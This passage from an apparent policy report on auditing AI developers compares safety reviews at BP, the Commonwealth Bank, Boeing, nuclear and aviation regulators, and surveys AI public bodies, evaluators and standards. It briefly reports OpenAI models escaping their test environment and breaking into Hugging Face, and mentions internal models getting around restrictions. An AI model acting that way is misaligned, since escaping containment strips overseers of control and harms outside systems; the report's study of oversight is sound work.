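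The evidence from the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State conflicted. Few of the panel's interviewees thought that production overrode process safety, and only 5% of maintenance technicians doubted management's commitment. Yet 41% of those technicians agreed that process safety was "secondary to achieving production goals" in their own work group. They may have trusted the refinery's managers more than their own supervisors. Some may also have misread the question, since agreeing with it was a criticism, whereas agreeing with the statement about slogans was praise. Further interviews with the technicians could help show which explanation is right.

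Whiting shows why reviewers also need to look at records. Its operators gave some of the most favourable survey answers about management, but the pressure readings from the rupture disks had been in the logs for two years. People can sincerely believe that safety comes first and still get used to a fault. Once it seems normal, they don't complain about it, so neither the survey nor an ordinary interview would probably have revealed it.

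The survey percentages need careful interpretation. The panel treated a negative response above 20% as deserving management's attention, but it acknowledged that no percentage proves a culture strong or weak. It had no earlier survey to show whether responses were improving and no results from other companies. Publishing the questionnaire could have made comparisons possible if other companies had used it. *The impact of the BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) describes a survey of 384 subscribers to a process-safety mailing list, conducted two years after the panel's report came out. Most knew the report and thought its findings applied beyond BP, but they indicated that few organisations had used the panel's questionnaire.

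### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

The Commonwealth Bank's profits were reassuring, but in August 2017 Australia's financial-crime agency took the bank to court for breaking money-laundering rules, in part by failing to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time. Several earlier incidents had already damaged the bank's reputation. Later that month the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability. Money Management reported in *Commbank enters EU after adverse APRA report card* (2018) that APRA had acted at the government's behest.

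APRA appointed John Laker, Jillian Broadbent and Graeme Samuel to conduct the inquiry. Laker, who had chaired APRA until 2014, knew how banks worked, but a panel he led was poorly placed to judge whether APRA should have noticed the problems sooner. The bank cooperated, according to APRA (2018). In its February 2018 progress report, the panel declined to give preliminary conclusions until it had collected and weighed all the evidence. It delivered its final report at the end of April, about eight months after the inquiry was announced.

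*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. The board and senior executives did not pay enough attention to risks that would not show up quickly in the accounts, such as breaking the law or mistreating customers. Nobody on the executive committee was clearly responsible for some of the most important risks, and staff were slow to report problems upwards and to fix them. The system for managing operational risk looked better on paper than it was in practice. Until the bank was taken to court, senior managers lost little pay when risks were badly handled. The panel also thought that colleagues were too trusting and polite to challenge one another.

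Profits are a poor guide to whether a bank is obeying anti-money-laundering law, and may even rise for a while if it spends too little on compliance. Directors who see good results every quarter have less reason to ask about a computer system that is failing to report cash deposits.

APRA published the report on 1 May 2018. *The CBA APRA Report*, by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, said that the bank had agreed to carry out all 35 recommendations. Rather than rely on this promise, APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Holding capital is expensive for a bank because it could otherwise pay the money out or use it to support more lending.

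The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking. According to the Commonwealth Bank (2018), it had 60 days to agree with APRA on a plan that gave every item a deadline and a responsible executive. An APRA-approved independent reviewer would report to APRA on progress every three months. APRA halved the extra capital requirement in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022, once it was satisfied with the bank's progress. The bank therefore had a financial reason to finish the work long after press coverage of the report had faded.

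### The expert panel on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety management. The panel also had to examine delegated certification, in which Boeing employees carry out some of the checks on new aircraft for the FAA. These employees are supposed to put the FAA's requirements first, although Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

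The FAA named 24 experts in January 2023. They came from NASA, the FAA, trade unions, airlines and other parts of the aviation industry, and included Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister had died in the second crash. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites. Like the Baker Panel, they were not asked to investigate particular accidents.

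In its February 2024 report, the panel found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed the frameworks set by the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. But many employees did not know what the new safety-management system was for or how it worked. The procedures were complicated and kept changing, and staff were unsure which of several channels to use for reporting hazards. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture.

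Boeing's executives may have been sincere. They had helped create the system and heard about it constantly, while a mechanic might encounter it only as another training course. Managers at BP's refineries were also more confident than the people below them. An auditor who asks only executives about safety culture will probably get an honest but overly favourable answer.

The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, which the panel thought had helped. But it found that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay or layoffs. This could discourage employees from failing a design that the company badly wants approved, even if nobody threatens them.

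In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its report, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations and asked Boeing to produce an action plan within six months. Two days after the report came out, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan addressing both the panel's findings and the FAA's own audit of Boeing's production lines. Boeing might have had longer without the accident.

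### The four reviews compared

| Review | Trigger | Who appointed the reviewers | Main evidence | Published? | Pressure to act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Three Mile Island accident | The operators' own institute | Regular plant visits by a team that includes staff of other operators | No | Other chief executives, insurers, the NRC |
| Baker Panel | Texas City explosion | BP, at the CSB's urging | Over 700 interviews, a survey of 7,451 workers, technical reviews, documents | Yes | Publicity and a monitor reporting to BP's board |
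| Commonwealth Bank inquiry | Money-laundering case and other incidents | APRA | The bank's risk frameworks and how staff applied them | Yes | Extra capital and quarterly reports to APRA |
| Boeing panel | Two 737 MAX crashes | The FAA, on Congress's orders | Over 250 interviews, seven surveys, documents | Yes | The FAA's demand for a plan within 90 days |

All four arrangements began after serious harm. Only INPO visits companies regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong, which gives it a chance to find a problem before it causes an accident. The published reviews told outsiders far more than INPO does. BP's reviewers depended most on the company they were examining, which had appointed them and was expected to pay for their work. That arrangement has a troubled history in financial auditing. They still produced a highly critical report, perhaps because the CSB was watching and because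 Baker and his colleagues had reputations to protect.

### What carries over to AI developers

The methods of the BP and Boeing reviews would carry over fairly easily to AI developers. An auditor could ask researchers, security staff and executives whether release dates lead people to cut corners, and compare their answers. The auditor could then hold private interviews, and after that check test reports and deployment logs. The Baker Panel's rule barring company lawyers from workers' interviews would also suit AI developers well. It gave workers far more protection than OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors do.

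Anonymity would be harder to protect at AI companies than at BP. The Baker Panel's minimum of 15 people per group would hide the results of many specialist teams, perhaps including the one that assesses catastrophic risks. Combining that team's results with a larger department's would protect its members but could obscure the most important answers. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, so a finding that delays a release could cost them money even if nobody learns who spoke. Few AI researchers have a union, whereas most of BP's hourly workers had one, and it helped draw up the lists from which the panel chose people to interview.

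The most useful warning from BP may be that a company can reduce its small failures and still be exposed to a disaster. The developer of a popular chatbot can count small failures, such as rude answers or bad advice, and show that they are falling. That is little evidence of whether a thief could copy the model's weights, or whether an internal model could get around its restrictions. Strong revenue could reassure an AI developer's board just as profits reassured the Commonwealth Bank's. An auditor should ask which number the directors look at first, and what could go badly wrong while that number improves.

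AI has a much shorter accident record than aviation or oil refining, but safety reviews do not need to rely on accident records alone. The Baker Panel thought past process accidents were of limited use for predicting new ones because they were too rare and their causes too varied. It recommended adding leading indicators, which track conditions that tend to come before an accident, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection. An AI developer could similarly count required tests unfinished at release, security alerts nobody had examined, and known faults left unrepaired past their deadline.

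Refinery engineers know from long experience why an overdue inspection is dangerous. BP's reviewers could also check the company against federal regulations and detailed industry guidance on alarms, heaters and building locations. AI auditors have less experience and guidance to rely on, so they might count unfinished tests accurately without knowing whether those tests would have found the danger.

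INPO's peer review system would be the hardest to copy. American power companies in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so an engineer visiting another company's plant was not visiting a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic would see a direct rival's plans, and either company might suspect the other of giving it a bad grade to slow it down. With only a few developers, there would also be few reviewers to choose from, and an unfavourable finding published without the company's name would be easy to trace.

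An expert panel can still review a company that has few competitors. Boeing has only one large rival in big passenger jets, yet the FAA found 24 people to review it. The Baker Panel included retired executives and people from other industries. An AI panel could include specialists in security, aviation or nuclear safety, but it would also need people who understand how frontier models are trained. Many of those people work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to.

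Secrecy limits all these arrangements, but the older cases suggest it can be managed. BP's reviewers saw sensitive material and published detailed criticism without revealing the technical knowledge needed to run a refinery. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI developers could show their most sensitive information to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Model weights are a harder case than most refinery documents, but a governance auditor seldom needs a copy and can usually work from access logs and records of who approved what.

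It is much less clear whether AI developers would suffer from one another's accidents. A disaster at one company could bring strict new laws for all of them or frighten customers away from AI in general, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals. Nuclear operators could gain little from a competitor's accident and, under the Price-Anderson Act, might have to help pay for it. AI developers have no equivalent duty. A law or a shared insurance fund could create one, which would give each developer a reason to care about the others' controls. Without it, an AI equivalent of INPO would lack much of the pressure that made INPO work.

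Research on other industries supports this caution. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American schemes for enforcing security standards, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect an industry-run certification scheme for AI to give developers less incentive to join than government rules or conditions on federal contracts would, and probably to have more lenient requirements. They also see advantages, because developers would bring technical knowledge and might take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The study is about protecting AI systems from theft and misuse, and its ratings are judgments, since nobody has yet tried the schemes it proposes. Still, Peach Bottom's owner also belonged to an industry-run scheme, and it changed course only after a regulator had shut the plant.

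APRA's extra capital requirement may be the most promising measure to adapt, because it kept pressure on the bank for four years without closing it. AI developers do not have to hold capital against their risks as banks do, so a government would need some other restriction that lasts until the developer has fixed its problems. It might limit the developer's public contracts, for example, or require outside approval for each major release. To lift the restriction at the right time, the government would also need a regulator able to tell whether the developer has fixed the problems or only written a good plan for fixing them.

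## Whether public institutions and evaluators are competent for the task

A government that restricts a developer until it has fixed its problems needs someone who can tell whether it has fixed them. Institutional competence is an institution's ability to do its assigned job, and an auditor can test it in six parts: mandate, expertise, money, access to information, independence and power to act. Strength in one part seldom makes up for weakness in another. Skilled testers with no right to see an unreleased model must wait for the developer to show it to them. A regulator that can impose heavy fines but employs nobody who understands the test results won't know when to fine a developer.

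An institution can look competent on paper but have achieved little, so the auditor needs two kinds of evidence for each part.

| Part | Evidence on paper | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A law or charter that names the risks the institution must deal with | Cases it took on, and cases it passed to another body that also declined them |
| Expertise | Job descriptions, qualifications, training plans | A serious fault that its staff found and the company had missed |
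| Money | An approved budget, and the number of years it covers | Posts filled, and tests dropped for lack of staff or computing time |
| Access to information | A legal right or a contract to see models, records and employees | Requests made, how long the answers took, and what the company refused |
| Independence | Rules on appointments, dismissals and conflicts of interest | A decision that hurt a powerful interest, and what happened to the official who made it |
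| Power to act | Authority to fine, suspend, order changes or publish | An occasion when it used that authority and the company changed course |

An institution that is new, or whose industry behaves well, will have little to enter in the right-hand column. The auditor can then test its staff with an exercise. For example, the auditor might give them an invented test report containing three serious errors, and record how many they find and how long their warning takes to reach someone who can stop a release.

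Older fields have much the same requirements. In their study of American security rules, Mitch and colleagues conclude that a working scheme depends on leadership and institutional capacity, as well as clear requirements and ways to check and enforce compliance. When any of these was weak, more companies fell short. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects a nuclear regulator to have enough staff and money, to be independent of the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to have access to plants at any time. It also expects the regulator to be free to explain its decisions to the public without asking permission.

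### How outsiders review national authorities

Three international programmes already examine whether national authorities can do their jobs. The most systematic is in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited 187 of its 193 member states since 1999. Its auditors examine how well a state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and do not rate the airlines. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the results for 2022 to 2024.

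ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements". Its auditors work through a standard list of questions (790 in the edition used for those three years), each belonging to one element. If the state cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark it unsatisfactory. The state's score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply to it. A state with no aircraft manufacturers might have 700 applicable questions, and it would score 70% if 490 of its answers were satisfactory. The average for the 159 states that ICAO reviewed between 2014 and 2024 is 68.67%.

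| Critical element | Average in 2014 (%) | Average in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Authorities with defined functions, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
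| 8. Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements cover the oversight system a state has set up, and the last three cover how the state uses it. Over ten years, scores on the first five rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while scores on the last three rose by only 3.7. States in ICAO's western and central African region average almost 83% for their aviation laws but under 36% for resolving safety problems, which suggests that it is much easier to pass a law than to make an airline fix a problem.

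The formula gives every question the same weight, so a state could score 95% and still fail the question on whether its inspectors may ground an aircraft. ICAO partly addresses this by calculating a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. It can also declare a "significant safety concern", which, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, means that the state is not providing enough oversight to ensure that operators meet international standards. ICAO publishes each country's score, and governments care about the results. According to the law firm Deneys (2026), South Africa raised its score from 91.23% in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, which put it eighth in the world. Such a rise shows that a state has fixed faults ICAO had already found, but it is weaker evidence about faults that no question covers.

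The scores at least go down as well as up. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, the scores of 50 states had risen, by about 21 points on average, and those of 39 had fallen, by about 15.

The IAEA's reviews of nuclear regulators are gentler. A government invites the agency to send senior regulators from other countries, and assesses itself against the agency's safety standards before they arrive. The visitors read documents, interview officials and watch an inspection, then list good practices, recommendations and milder suggestions. The agency gives no score and warns against comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive.

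The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Their teams compare a country's bank supervision with international standards and run stress tests, which estimate whether the banks would survive a severe shock. The two institutions assess developing countries together, and the IMF assesses rich countries by itself. Any government could decline an assessment for the first decade, and the United States did not have one until after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the IMF made the financial stability part compulsory for the countries whose financial sectors matter most to the global financial system.

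### The IAEA in Japan, 2007

In June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima disaster, the IAEA reviewed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the Japanese regulator responsible for the plant. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, visited for six days. NISA had asked for the review to cover nuclear power plants but not radiation protection. The IAEA calls such a mission "neither an inspection nor an audit" and describes it as a way for regulators to learn from one another.

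The team found that responsibility for nuclear safety was split among NISA, a separate safety commission and an organisation that carried out some of NISA's inspections, and it described their duties as "intertwined". It noted that NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, but that the government was cutting administrative posts by 5% over five years and moved officials to new jobs every two or three years. The team also observed that accidents abroad usually didn't lead to safety improvements until something similar had happened in Japan.

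NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and was attached to the ministry's energy agency. The team nevertheless judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, and suggested only that future legislation might make that independence clearer. Alongside this judgment, the team cited a legal duty on the minister to put safety first and a ministry plan based on that duty, both of which are evidence on paper in the terms of the table above.

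The most important passage concerns accidents beyond the design basis, which is the set of accidents and natural events that a plant's designers have to prepare for. The team recorded that Japan had no legal rules for these more severe accidents, because the authorities considered the plants safe enough already. Operators prepared for them voluntarily, at NISA's urging. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to such accidents, but did not include this among its five high priorities for NISA, one of which was better relations with industry.

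In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government's investigation committee found, in the *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, that accident planning in Japan had dealt only with failures starting inside a plant and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had not prepared adequately for a tsunami larger than the design assumed. The nuclear regulator, NISA, had known that it needed to revise national guides in light of the IAEA's standards, but had mostly failed to do so. It had begun to consider what would happen if a natural disaster and a nuclear accident struck together, but asked the government's disaster council to review the question only three days before the earthquake.

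A parliamentary commission went further, concluding after 900 hours of hearings that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The 2007 team had almost the opposite impression, that NISA overruled the operators instead of listening to them. These descriptions may both be accurate, because a regulator can dictate hundreds of small technical decisions and still let the industry make the expensive ones. Preparation for severe accidents, for example, was voluntary.

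In 2015 the IAEA's director-general blamed the Fukushima accident on a widespread belief in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report* adds that neither the regulators nor the government had challenged this belief. The IAEA's own team had recorded it in 2007 and responded with a suggestion.

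Japan didn't act on some of what the reviewers did say, so they were not the only ones at fault. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA mission, told reporters that the 2007 team had raised problems with inspections and Japan had never dealt with them. The later team raised them again, the Associated Press reported in *IAEA* (2016). The IAEA's guidelines call for a follow-up mission two to four years after the first, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, but Japan had not applied for one by the time of the accident. ICAO's procedure is stricter, because an unsatisfactory answer stays on a state's record until the state has resolved every fault behind it and ICAO has checked the evidence.

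Sweden's nuclear regulator had earlier taken outside review much more seriously. After an incident at the Barsebäck plant exposed gaps in the regulator's safety reviews, its director commissioned outsiders to examine whether his staff were capable of doing them, and acted on the advice.

Japan replaced NISA after the disaster. In 2016 an IAEA official praised the new system for giving the regulator clearer responsibilities and greater authority, though the visiting team still wanted better inspections and more skilled staff.

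### The IMF in Ireland, 2006

The IMF's 2006 assessment of Ireland went wrong in a similar way. Irish banks had lent heavily against property during a long boom. The IMF noted the rise in household debt and the risks in the housing market, but considered the outlook for the financial system positive, partly because the main banks had passed their stress tests. In September 2008 the Irish government had to guarantee the banks' debts, and in November 2010 it needed a rescue from the European Union and the IMF.

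The result of a stress test depends heavily on the shock the testers assume. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and €8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If borrowers default on 10% of the loans and the bank loses 40% of the value of each, it loses €4 billion and survives. If they default on 25% and the bank loses 60%, it loses €15 billion and fails. Irish house prices eventually fell by about half, much further than the testers had assumed.

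In 2010 Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, investigated the supervisors' part in Ireland's banking crisis. He found that they had been too deferential to the banks, and had spent too much effort checking the banks' governance and procedures and too little judging for themselves how risky the loans were. This should worry anyone who audits governance, because a bank could have well-kept minutes, a risk committee and a clear chain of responsibility, and still have lent far too much to property developers.

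In both countries the reviewers saw the danger but gave it too little weight. They were informed and careful, but they were guests of the governments they were reviewing, had limited time, and were assessing systems that had not yet failed. A review of AI institutions would face similar conditions, since no AI disaster on the scale of Fukushima has yet shown which weaknesses matter most. Reviewers could at least state how bad the result would be if each reassuring assumption proved false, and put the worst cases at the top of the report, however unlikely they seem. A review of Japan written this way would have reported on its first page that the country had no law on accidents beyond the design basis.

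### Three public bodies for AI

The EU AI Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are the best-known public bodies that examine frontier AI, and they have very different powers.

| | EU AI Office | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | European Commission | Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
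| Main task | Enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Testing models and helping to write standards | Testing models and researching serious risks |
| Access to developers | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power to act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | None of its own |

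The AI Office is far ahead on paper in access and power, but it has had little time to build a record because the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. An auditor would want to know which developers the office has asked for documents, how quickly they complied and whether anyone in the office could tell if something was missing. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that figure overstates its strength as a regulator because some of them promote AI research and the use of AI in European industry.

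The UK institute, by contrast, is stronger in practice than on paper, at least in expertise and access. It has no legal right to see a model before release and cannot block its release, yet its pre-release tests have helped developers find and fix faults, as Brundage and colleagues reported. The British government gave its predecessor taskforce £100 million in 2023, a large sum for a body of this kind, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The UK institute's record of cooperation does not show how it would fare with a developer that refused to cooperate, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the results are becoming awkward.

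All three bodies belong to a government department, or in the EU's case the Commission, that also wants the AI industry to grow. NISA was in the same position. This does not show that any of them has gone easy on a company, and the arrangement is practical because such departments already know the industry. But under the IAEA's requirement that a regulator be independent of those who promote the industry, the independence of all three would be in question. An auditor would look for a finding that embarrassed the department or delayed something a minister wanted, and check whether it was published unaltered.

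CAISI's position became alarming in 2026, if Dean Ball's account is right. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written that June, Ball says senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within a few days of his appointment. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's release of its Mythos model, and could not even talk to other government agencies.

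Ball knows the subject well, having worked on AI policy in the White House, but he isn't neutral. He has a connection with OpenAI, although his essay disclaims any link to the company's views, and he co-wrote a paper with Brundage and many others arguing for private auditors. His claim about the stop-work order also rests on other people's reports. An auditor should treat both claims as leads, and could settle them fairly quickly with the appointment papers, the order itself and a few interviews.

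Elsewhere in the government, Ball says, an executive order had set up a testing programme for frontier models that was supposed to be voluntary but became a licensing system in practice. He reports that the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He says nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, because there was no standard to meet.

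If this is accurate, the American government had shown that it could stop a release, while CAISI, the one body with staff trained to judge whether it should, was sitting idle. The White House had the power and CAISI had the expertise, so an audit of only one of them would have missed the problem. This is a reason to audit the governance landscape as a whole.

### METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators

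Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have some of the expertise that governments lack. They attracted little attention outside the field until the summer of 2026. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic then promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, that OpenAI's chief executive quickly endorsed the idea, and that President Trump encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator under a voluntary accord.

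METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Suppose it has 48, half of them can review companies, and a thorough review of one developer takes eight people six months. METR could then run three reviews at a time, or six a year. That might be enough to review each leading American developer annually, but it would leave nobody to review Chinese or European companies, return to a company after a change of management, or respond to an accident. METR's staff also design tests and carry out research, which many of them would presumably prefer to reviewing companies. The estimate of eight people for six months does not seem excessive, given that the Baker Panel interviewed more than 700 people at BP.

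The number of reviewers can grow with more funding. In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Large firms are also entering the field. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, to test its safeguards. But funding cannot quickly increase the number of people who understand how frontier models are trained, and evaluators have to compete for them with companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Werbach, who directs a laboratory on accountable AI at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the evaluators were "not robust enough right now".

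Evaluators' access is less secure than their finances because it still depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic has acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may reduce evaluators' access in either case. An engineer who has read about them and isn't sure which information counts as sensitive has good reason to avoid evaluators altogether.

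METR has nonetheless shown what a small team can do with good access. Two of its employees and a contractor investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR says it took no payment. The investigation is good evidence of METR's expertise but not of its power, since OpenAI had requested the work and METR could not have ordered the company to change anything afterwards.

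An auditor assessing Apollo Research would need the same facts: how many of its staff can review a company, how many developers they already work with, and what each developer has agreed to show them. The auditor should also add up the commitments of all the evaluators. If three developers each rely on the same six experts at METR and Apollo to respond to an emergency, each arrangement may look sound by itself, but together they would fail if two emergencies came in the same week.

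### Government or private auditors

People who agree that developers need outside scrutiny still disagree over whether governments or private auditors should provide most of it. Brundage and colleagues favour a range of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, arguing that this avoids depending entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. Ball's account of CAISI would support their argument, as would the Japanese government's practice of moving its nuclear officials to another job every two or three years. A private evaluator can pay more than a ministry, hire in weeks and keep its staff through a change of government.

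The main argument for a public auditor is that a private one can't make a company open its files. Mitch and colleagues rated four ways of improving security at AI developers, but security is only one part of what a governance auditor examines.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval required to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
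| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Light |

They don't say whether strict public enforcement or a lighter scheme is better. They think strict enforcement may be worth its cost if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, while someone who expects smaller harms could reasonably prefer the lighter scheme. The disagreement over who should do the auditing is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is. Two people might read the same evidence about CAISI's staff and draw opposite conclusions, because one thinks a weak regulator would be a nuisance and the other thinks it could be fatal.

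Each side also accuses the other of being easy to capture. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI developers for income and answer to no government will have an incentive to approve whatever they see. That is plausible, and it matters a great deal who pays evaluators and who decides what they publish. But NISA was a public body with legal powers and a public budget, and a parliamentary commission still concluded that the industry had captured it. Public funding does not guarantee independence, particularly when the government wants the industry to succeed.

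The dispute has moved towards a compromise in which private organisations would do the examining and governments would license and supervise them. Fathom proposed this in 2025 under the name "independent verification organisations". In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes the idea. California's governor has since signed two laws on it, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both California bills in August, and OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. Their support is not evidence that the auditors will be strict, since companies facing regulation have reason to prefer rules they expect to meet easily.

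Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the firms that audit American companies. The non-profit would be able to withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

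A government that uses licensing still needs its own experts. NISA relied on a separate organisation for some of its inspections. That organisation had about 460 staff, more than NISA had working on nuclear safety, and the two depended almost entirely on each other. The IAEA requires a regulator to have full-time staff who can either carry out safety reviews or evaluate consultants' reviews. ICAO lets states delegate oversight to regional bodies or industry associations, which helps small countries, but it still holds the state responsible and expects it to keep enough staff to understand what those bodies report.

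A government that licenses AI auditors would need staff with the same kind of expertise. They could be fewer in number than the auditors, and they could leave most of the interviews and record checks to others. But they would need to be skilled enough to notice, when reading a favourable report on a frontier developer, that the auditor had tested the wrong version of the model. They would also need the authority to make the auditor test the right version and to delay the release until that was done.

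## Standards and how to tell whether they have been adopted

Frontier developers can now choose from several sets of outside rules, as well as their own, and most say they follow at least one. But "following" can mean anything from signing a statement to passing an outside check.

A standard is a written, agreed set of requirements or practices that an auditor can check conduct against. The table separates two kinds of standard from two other documents that auditors use in much the same way.

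| Document | What it covers | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system standard | How an organisation assigns responsibility, finds risks and corrects mistakes | ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies |
| Technical standard | A measurable property of a product, or a method of testing it | A file format that records whether an image came from an AI model | Standards bodies and industry groups |
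| Code of practice | Steps a company can take to meet a law | The safety and security chapter of the EU's code | Experts appointed by a public authority |
| Safety framework | The dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, and what it will do if it finds them | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The developer |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. A developer might have an orderly process for reviewing test results, as a management-system standard requires, while the tests themselves measure the wrong thing. A technical standard could correct the tests but wouldn't require anyone to review the results. A safety framework may cover both, but the developer can rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

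### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company must also audit these arrangements internally and have its senior managers review them. But it decides which parts of its business they cover and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

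Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these certifiers since 2025, and national accreditation bodies check them. Schellman, a firm accredited by an American body, issued Anthropic's certificate, which Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business also held certificates.

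A certificate shows that an outsider examined how the company manages AI and found that it met the standard, not that the company's models are safe. Suppose a developer decides to release a model if fewer than 5% of attempts to misuse it succeed. The certifier can check that managers approved this limit, that staff ran the tests and that somebody recorded the results, but the developer still largely decides whether 5% is low enough.

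The certificate may also cover less of the company than its customers assume. CEPA notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for only parts of their AI operations. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by IBM employees Gauthier and Leist, explains that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. The software company ServiceNow mentions its certificate's limited scope in a footnote. OpenAI describes a wider system that covers its consumer and business products and models, but it isn't obvious whether that includes a research model that only its own engineers use. An auditor would read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

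Anthropic called its certificate independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". A hurried reader could think Schellman had checked whether Anthropic keeps the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a different document. Gomez and colleagues say that ISO certificates and similar security reports support narrow technical claims.

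### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern (policies, responsibilities and culture), map (what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (testing and tracking the risks) and manage (deciding which risks to deal with first and acting on them).

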